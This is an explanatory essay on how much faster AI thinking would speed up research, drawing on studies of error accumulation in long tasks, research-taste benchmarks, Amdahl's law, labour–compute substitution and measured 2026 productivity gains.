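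Restarting helps less on some problems. On a block-stacking puzzle, Gomes, Selman and Kautz found no heavy tail, and restarting only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23. People also can't start over as completely as a computer can, because they remember what they believed last time.

A faster mind should usually give up after the same amount of thinking as a slow one, and so after much less clock time. But starting again sometimes requires more than thinking. Suppose each fresh start in the earlier example also requires five days of setting up equipment. At ordinary speed, giving up after a day is still faster than persisting, taking 60 days on average instead of 95. At 10× speed, giving up after the same amount of thinking takes 51 days on average, while persisting takes 14. A fast mind should therefore drop an idea quickly if it can find a replacement by thinking, but persist longer if a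 replacement means waiting for the outside world.

An AI agent can also return to an earlier point in its work rather than persist or start over. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had agents save their work at intervals so that they could go back, knowing what had gone wrong since. These agents completed more long engineering tasks than agents using the comparison methods. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) considers rules under which a model either commits to its current answer or gives up on a problem it seems unable to solve within its budget.

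### Small mistakes in long tasks

The chemist's 5 per cent error rate sets how far she can get without help, however fast she works. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, put this as a formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, the longest task it can complete with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. With p at 95 per cent, the model has an even chance of completing about 13 steps. At 99 per cent it can manage 69, and at 99.9 per cent 693. An improvement from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks trivial on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long. A speed-up leaves p alone, so the model reaches the same 13 steps sooner and then goes wrong sooner.

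To test whether real models follow this formula, the researchers gave them a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best model in the main comparison, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake when it answered without reasoning first.

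The models also made more mistakes per turn as they went on, which the formula doesn't allow for. Sinha and colleagues tested two explanations by rewriting the record of each model's earlier answers. When they made every past answer correct, small models still did worse at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the length of the text was a problem. With all-correct records, models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But when the researchers planted wrong answers, the large models made more mistakes too. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue a text plausibly will continue an error-filled one with more errors.

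Models that reasoned before each answer did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers noticed that these models never referred back to their previous answers. That works for addition, since the model can start the sum again, but a long research project depends on its earlier results. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes agents that make a small mistake early, such as leaving out a filter when they select data, and then treat the result as correct from then on. They tend to patch the immediate problem without rechecking the original assumption.

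Reasoning also let models go much further in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues looked for the longest sum each model could do with at least 80 per cent accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps and Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one uncorrected mistake in every 10,000 steps. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Even with GPT-5's reliability, a mind could take many steps without feedback on a task of this kind before it went wrong.

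METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, compared agents' success on 170 tasks, mainly in software, with the time the tasks took people. Ord (2025) found in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the results fitted well with a constant risk of failure for each minute a person would need. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one day's work has a 25 per cent chance of completing two. Running the agent faster wouldn't change the risk, because it is measured per minute of a person's time.

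Ord withdrew that model in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis of METR's data in which the risk falls as a task proceeds, and falls faster for people than for AI agents. This would favor long chains of thought, since the later steps would be less risky than the early ones.

But in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) shows that such data can't establish this. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1 per cent risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 20 per cent risk. The average risk at the first step is 10.5 per cent. After ten steps, most attempts at the riskier tasks have failed, so the average risk among the attempts still running is only 3 per cent, although no task has become safer. Ord had noted this possibility in a footnote to his earlier paper. Zhao proves that the published curves are compatible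 with a risk that falls, stays level or rises within each task.

Zhao then tested directly whether the same steps go worse in a longer task. A small Qwen model worked through a chain of sums, each using the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. An OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when its chains went from 48 steps to 96.

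So a long task can be harder from the start, before any errors build up. When Zhao gave the Qwen model the correct answer to step 24 and asked for the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate returned to that of a short task. The chemist's evening result provides the same remedy, but somebody has to know the correct answer at the halfway point.

These were two fairly small models doing arithmetic, and the evidence on agents is unsettled. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) concludes that an agent's risk of failure accelerates as it runs, and reports that performance can collapse within sixteen steps when an agent directs itself.

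### AI research without outside checks

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) applies the worry about feedback to AI research as a whole. He argues that once AI systems can do AI research, they will mostly get better at passing their own tests. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Many forecasters expect instead that these systems will quickly make themselves better than people at everything, without leaving the data centre.

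Reed starts from the premise that most skills require practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on. The internet contains a lot of computer code, which is what programmers produce, but for most other work it contains only descriptions and advice. Reed suggests that training a model on these is like training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

Reed considers three ways a data centre full of fast researchers might escape this. They could find methods that learn more from each example, but he replies that these don't help if there are no examples. They could simulate the missing experience, but they couldn't tell whether a simulation of, say, an election was accurate, and some of the information doesn't exist until real customers or voters decide. Or they could build a system that learns quickly once it is deployed, but Reed doubts that they could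 tell a good learning method from a bad one without a varied set of real problems to test it on.

His most vivid evidence is his own experience with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, and the plan is usually useless within five minutes of play. More preparation of the same sort would presumably have made the plan more elaborate but no more useful.

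This is the chemist's problem on a large scale, with the added danger that a flawed test rewards the wrong thing. How serious it is depends on the field. Reed makes an exception for coding, and mathematical proofs can also be checked inside a data centre, so he doesn't dispute fast progress in either field. Elsewhere, his claim that the relevant data don't exist is often too strong. Companies have records of past negotiations, engineers have decades of test results, and a system that learned efficiently might need only a few examples. If skills transfer between fields more than Reed expects, practice at coding and mathematics would also help in other fields. Reed himself says that part of the argument is a guess.

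Recent measurements give him some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays a report that AI systems are still improving exponentially at some tasks but are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show a gap at one moment, but they can't establish whether contact with the real world is the only way to close it.

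### Einstein's wrong turn

Albert Einstein spent more than two years on a dead end while developing general relativity, his theory of gravity. In a notebook from 1912 and early 1913, he wrote equations that were very close to the right ones. He rejected them, largely because he thought they failed to reproduce Newton's law where gravity is weak. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published different equations, which were wrong.

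Evidence against the new theory was available almost at once. Mercury's orbit slowly turns, and Newton's theory could not explain 43 arcseconds of that turning per century. Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that the new equations predicted 18. Einstein kept the theory. A faulty calculation had convinced him that it handled rotation correctly, and he had an argument that equations of the kind he had abandoned were impossible. In September 1915 he found that the theory failed for rotation. By the end of November he had published the correct equations, which gave 43 arcseconds for Mercury.

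If a 50× Einstein had gone through the same thoughts in the same order, he would have wasted just as much thinking, but the detour would have taken less than three weeks of clock time instead of about 29 months. The case favours speed in this respect, because he needed no new observation to escape the detour. The failure over rotation was a matter of calculation, and he had known the figure for Mercury all along.

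But Einstein didn't develop the theory alone. In the spring of 1915 the Italian mathematician Tullio Levi-Civita objected by letter to one of his proofs, and they argued about it for weeks. That summer Einstein lectured on the theory in Göttingen, where David Hilbert took up the problem and became a rival. If Einstein had thought 50 times faster, waiting a week for a reply would have felt like waiting a year, and he might have spent that year building further on the wrong equations. Nobody can say how much later he would have doubted them without these exchanges.

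An observation might also have helped. The 1913 theory predicted that the Sun would bend starlight about half as much as the correct theory predicts. The astronomer Erwin Freundlich travelled to Crimea to measure the bending during the eclipse of August 1914, but the First World War broke out and the Russians interned him. Even if Einstein had thought faster, he would still have had to wait for the eclipse and then for the end of the war.

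The story also ended well, which is partly why people tell it. Einstein later spent most of his last thirty years looking for a unified theory of gravity and electromagnetism and never found one. At 50× speed, thirty years of work would have taken about seven months, leaving him the rest of the time for something else if he had been willing to stop.

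## From thinking speed to research progress

Most research involves some waiting, as when astronomers had to wait for an eclipse to test Einstein's theory. To predict how much research would speed up if thinking were faster, a forecaster has to decide how much of research is thinking and what happens to the rest.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes how two earlier forecasting models estimated AI research progress. They divided AI research into many tasks and estimated the share that AI systems could do. They calculated total research effort from that share, the computing power available to run those systems, and the computing power left for experiments. They then used a growth equation like the one Bloom and colleagues used to estimate how much that effort would improve software. In such a model, faster thinking counts as extra labour, so the forecast depends on how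 much extra labour can achieve when experiments don't speed up.

### The part that stays slow

The simplest answer is Amdahl's law again, this time with thinking as the part that speeds up. If a fraction p of research time is thinking, and thinking becomes s times as fast, the pace of research rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

If half of research time is thinking, a tenfold speed-up in thinking makes research 1.8 times as fast, and a hundredfold speed-up makes it 1.98 times as fast. No speed-up in thinking alone can double the speed of research. If thinking takes up 90 per cent of the time, a hundredfold speed-up makes research about nine times as fast.

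In AI research, the slow part is mostly training and testing models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved a model. People can also become the slow part. Anthropic's bottleneck is now human review of the code Claude writes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

But p isn't fixed, because people reorganise their work when part of it takes less time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If half their time had gone on other work, and each piece of code still needed as much of that work as before, their output of code could at most have doubled. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled what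 a researcher at Anthropic gets done. This assumes that each line of code is as useful as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. One reader replied that AI lets people test more product ideas but that they find good ones "about as often as before". This could mean that the same share of ideas turn out to be good, in which case people find more good ideas each month, or that they find the same number each month, in which case the extra code has gained them very little.

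In the reading group on Bostrom's book, *Superintelligence 5* asked how much faster economic growth would be if people were ten times faster. One participant suggested imagining instead that physics had become ten times slower. Sunlight would be a tenth as strong, crops would take ten times as long to grow, and cars would travel at 10 km/h. Office work would hardly change, except that computers would feel like those of the mid-2000s. Another pointed out that a farmer working ten times faster wouldn't get ten summers a year. A third assumed that people would think faster but move no faster. He thought they could master several professions and a manager could supervise fifty people instead of five, but he wasn't sure how many more people could write a coherent 100-page document.

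If 70 per cent of all work sped up tenfold and the rest stayed the same, output would rise by a factor of 2.7, by Amdahl's law. That would be a single jump. For growth to stay higher, research would have to stay faster. If half of research is thinking, a tenfold speedup in thinking would make research only 1.8 times as fast, because the other half would take as long as before.

### More thought for each experiment

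Amdahl's law assumes that a fast thinker needs as many experiments as a slow one. But a researcher who thinks 100 times faster can think far more about what to try next while she waits for each result. If that extra thinking improves her choice of experiments, she needs fewer of them, so the slow part of her work shrinks too.

AI researchers call the skill of choosing problems and experiments "research taste". *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* describes it as a multiplier on computing power, because a researcher who picks the right experiment learns more from the same machines. It quotes the claim in *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, that without better choice of experiments, faster AI research would soon hit sharply diminishing returns.

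In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how much chip time better research choices save. They devised eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as training a language model or selecting its training data. The AI model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every test, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one chip for up to 40 hours. The researchers also recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each problem as the baseline. If that attempt needed 20 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and the model needed 10, the model's multiplier was 2.

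The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much experimenting as the best expert. The multiplier mainly measures ability, since it compares different minds.

Jaffe and Sherburn ran Claude Opus 5.0 with different amounts of reasoning, and its multiplier rose with the amount. They then did not let it sit idle until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It began writing down numerical predictions before seeing the results, setting conditions for abandoning an experiment and reading more widely. On six of the problems, it used its chip time 1.38 times as effectively as it did at its ordinary maximum effort. The interval runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may have made no difference.

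If the figure of 1.38 is right, it changes the earlier example only modestly. Suppose a researcher at 100× thinks ten times as long about each experiment, and each is worth 1.38 of the old ones. Her research goes 2.5 times as fast as at ordinary speed, compared with 1.98 times if she chooses experiments no better than before. Even with unlimited thinking speed, the speedup could not exceed 2.8. For faster thinking to make this kind of research ten times as fast, each experiment would have to be worth five of the old ones.

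A thinker who could predict every result wouldn't need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn had models predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier experiments. The simplest prediction is that the next score will equal the last. The models' error was about halfway between the error of that prediction and the error that randomness in training makes unavoidable. So thought could replace some experiments, but today's models still need to run most of them.

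The problems also came with a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid how the score worked on four of them, two models' multipliers fell by half or slightly more, though with so few problems this could be chance. An AI judge checked 540 of the models' final submissions for components that didn't already exist in the literature and found none. The human experts' submissions contained none either. The results therefore show how well a researcher can choose among known methods, but give little evidence about whether more thought leads to a new one.

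Forecasts are very sensitive to this skill. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the multiplier of the best models had doubled every three months since December 2025. They put this trend into the AI Futures Model, which estimates how fast AI progress could become once AI systems do all the coding. This raised the estimated chance that better research taste alone would make progress keep accelerating from 51 to 88 per cent. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that the ability to choose worthwhile problems, which they didn't measure, improves just as fast. The trend comes from new models replacing old ones, so the forecast is more about rising ability than about speed.

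### Three companies with the same computing

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate how much progress an AI company would gain from faster staff by considering how much it would lose if its staff were slower. They imagine three companies with the same total computing, each equal to ten million H100s (a common AI chip) running for a year.

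| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median for a leading AI company | The usual mix | All among the world's best |
| Chips running throughout | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp resembles a leading AI company in the near future. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI systems have taken over the research, with 200,000 copies working at 50× speed. Each copy does fifty years of thinking in one calendar year.

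SlowCorp has a week to work where NormalCorp has a year, and it has a fifth as many staff, none of them above the median. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's week of work in at most a tenth of its year, so SlowCorp would make at most a tenth of the progress. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp looks similar, with another factor of 50 in time and another improvement in staff. AutomatedCorp should therefore make at least roughly ten times as much progress as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who expects SlowCorp to make far less progress than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp to make only a little more, has to explain why the two steps differ.

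The number of staff rises fivefold in the first step, from 800 to 4,000, and fiftyfold in the second, from 4,000 to 200,000. The second increase is deliberately larger because each extra worker adds less in a larger company. Greenblatt and Lifland's figures amount to a parallelisation exponent of 0.7 for the first step and 0.3 for the second. Since 5^0.7 is about 3.1 and 50^0.3 is about 3.2, each step roughly triples effective labour.

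With an exponent as low as 0.3, a company also has a strong reason to prefer faster researchers to more researchers. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that about ten chips can run either one AI researcher at 50× speed or fifty at ordinary speed. The fifty would do only about three times as much work as one researcher at ordinary speed, while the single fast researcher would do fifty times as much thinking.

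They also assume that a lack of variety doesn't hold back the 200,000 AI copies doing the research. This is a substantial assumption, given how often language models repeated one another's product ideas.

The effect of speed is hard to isolate because the number of researchers, their ability and their thinking speed all change at once. A reader could accept the tenfold guess and still think that greater numbers contribute a factor of three, better researchers another three and faster thinking almost nothing. Even the factor of 50 is only partly speed, since it includes a factor of three because AI systems work around the clock, and something for better coordination. Per hour worked, each AI researcher therefore thinks at most about 17 times as fast as a person.

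### Why the gain might be smaller than the loss

Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp might help less than going from NormalCorp to SlowCorp hurts. One is that people lose time when they start a project or switch between tasks, so a week of work achieves less than a fiftieth of what a year does. They reply that a year may also be restrictive compared with fifty years, and that a sceptic can give SlowCorp two weeks instead of one. But they accept that having only a week is probably more restrictive.

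The best researchers may also matter much more than typical ones. SlowCorp loses its top researchers, while AutomatedCorp gains many more people as good as NormalCorp's best, but nobody better.

A deeper objection concerns the balance between labour and computing, which Greenblatt and Lifland compare to growing wheat. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows far less wheat, but a hundred times as much water hardly helps if the farm has no more land. Amdahl's law shows how uneven the effect can be. If half of research time is thinking, making the thinking 50 times slower makes the research about 25 times slower, but making it 50 times faster slightly less than doubles the pace.

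They reply that machine learning has never depended on a narrow balance. Researchers today use more than ten million times as much computing as they did at the time of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition program from 2012, and progress continued throughout. Critics answer that total computing is the wrong measure, because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers need experiments close to the size of the best current models. Those models have grown along with the total supply of computing, so the number of such experiments a company can run may hardly have risen. One critic doubted that any number of experiments on models the size of GPT-2, from 2019, would have led to today's reasoning models, because models that small couldn't learn the relevant skills.

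A defender can reply that AutomatedCorp could build smaller models and run many experiments near that size. If its final model used a thousandth of the computing power otherwise available, it would give up the equivalent of a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which very fast researchers might soon recover. Some ideas clearly carry over to larger models, because developers still use the transformer, which dates from 2017.

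Another critic pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for every employee and no established way to use them. An industry that had always had so few people would have automated far more of its experiments. SlowCorp may do badly mainly because the thought experiment puts it in a world organised for a larger workforce. If so, its losses are a poor guide to AutomatedCorp's gains.

In their most general reply, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine aliens who think 50 times slower than people and whose researchers are only as good as our median ones. Those aliens could make the same argument about their own future, with NormalCorp as the great leap. Greenblatt and Lifland argue that we should expect the two steps to be about equal unless we have a specific reason to think that returns to labour start to fall right at the human level.

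The thought experiment shows that human speed isn't special, but not that every step up in speed brings the same gain. If extra labour becomes gradually less useful as it outgrows the supply of experiments, the aliens would be right to expect a large gain and we would be right to expect a smaller one. AI companies also spend heavily on both staff and computing, which suggests that more of either would still be useful. Greenblatt and Lifland answer that a company can't simply buy employees who think faster, so its spending is little evidence of what they would be worth. The thought experiment is more useful for finding inconsistencies in a forecast than for estimating the size of the gain.

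### How far labour can replace computing

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, usually written σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is 0, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. When σ is above 1, plenty of one input can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The table shows how much the research effort would grow if labour increased and computing stayed the same, assuming the two start out equally important.

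| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

The second row is the same as Amdahl's law for research that is half thinking. The last row uses an estimate from *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025), which studied OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If companies respond by using far more computing per employee, computing and employees are good substitutes. On this basis, the paper estimated σ at 2.58.

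They then repeated the calculation using the number of near-frontier experiments instead of the amount of computing, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from 0. An elasticity of 0 would mean that extra thinkers achieve nothing without extra experiments. The answer therefore depends almost entirely on what researchers are short of, and Greenblatt and Lifland disagree with their critics about that.

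The data can't settle the question. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make their second estimate badly wrong. A year later, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence and still called it inconclusive. The paper suggests that AI companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare the results, or, much more cheaply, ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

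Many forecasters avoid the problem by setting σ to 1, which lets them use a simple exponent. For research in general, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the exponent on thinking at 0.7, because labour accounts for about 70 per cent of spending on research and development. Ten times as much thinking would then produce five times the research effort, and a hundred times as much would produce 25 times. Labour's share of spending is reasonable evidence of the effect of a small increase in labour, but it can't show the effect of a hundredfold increase.

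For AI research, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes

progress in algorithms = (speed of staff)^0.55 × (computing for experiments)^0.45.

If the staff worked four times as fast, algorithms would improve about 2.15 times as fast. Better algorithms account for only about two thirds of AI progress, and larger training runs for the rest, so overall progress would be about 1.75 times as fast. According to the post, plausible exponents on speed range from 0.3 to 0.7, and the formula is reliable only for speed increases of less than about thirtyfold.

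This formula can also separate the effect of speed from that of the other changes at AutomatedCorp. A 17× speed-up alone would make algorithms improve 4.8 times as fast, or 2.3 to 7.3 times as fast across the plausible exponents. That is well below Greenblatt and Lifland's best guess of 20 times for all the changes combined. According to the post, speeding up staff by some factor is worth much more than multiplying their number by the same factor.

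All these formulas treat labour as one substance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that they imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does on them per unit of computing. A speed-up that needed no extra chips would raise only the second. If L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do, research output can never exceed

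L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

however much AI labour there is. Here σ measures how well one research task can stand in for another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, the limit is 5.9 times what the people could do alone. If it can do 90 per cent, the limit is about 370 times. Raising the share of tasks that AI can do, which takes ability, therefore matters enormously once AI labour is plentiful.

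Tadepalli then asks whether AI research could keep accelerating with no new chips or people. That requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough, which happened in 49 per cent of his simulations. In 80 per cent of them, the amount of work per unit of computing was the tighter constraint. Speed is therefore important in his model, but only alongside rising ability. The model leaves out the computing needed for experiments, the constraint that most worries Greenblatt and Lifland's critics.

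### Measured speed-ups in 2026

Nobody has directly measured the effect of faster thinking on research, but there are now several estimates of how much AI tools speed up human researchers and programmers. These tools mostly speed up particular tasks, such as writing code, and people still do much of the thinking at the usual pace.

The most careful experiments have found small effects. METR (2026) reports that in early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer over tasks when they could use AI. In a later round, the developers who returned took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took 4 per cent less. The confidence intervals for both later estimates include zero. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the experiment did not include some of the developers and tasks that would have benefited most from AI.

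People's own estimates are higher. In a survey METR published in May 2026, the typical technical worker reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. If these answers are accurate, value rises roughly as speed to the power of 0.3 to 0.6, close to the range in the Redwood Research post. But METR's earlier experiments showed that such self-reports can be quite unreliable.

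Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity from Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company was using internally in April 2026. The Redwood Research post argues that this figure can't be taken at face value. Its best guess is that the AI tools were worth about as much as having everyone work 1.55 times as fast. By the formula above, that would speed up algorithmic progress by 27 per cent and overall AI progress by 18 per cent.

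Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold productivity figure to test whether AI was already accelerating its own progress. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculated that progress would accelerate without added people or computing if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 per cent. The best Claude models gained about 16 points between February 2025 and the spring of 2026. Even if productivity really had quadrupled, the gain would be only 9 per cent per point. They expect this percentage to rise as models improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn argue that it leaves out the benefit of better-chosen experiments.

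The most direct evidence on the pace of research comes from METR's work inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, when it saw internal data and scores for unreleased models and interviewed staff. According to Globaia's summary, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, and ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Most of the gain came from AI helping human researchers. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, though some of the researchers saw "signs of life".
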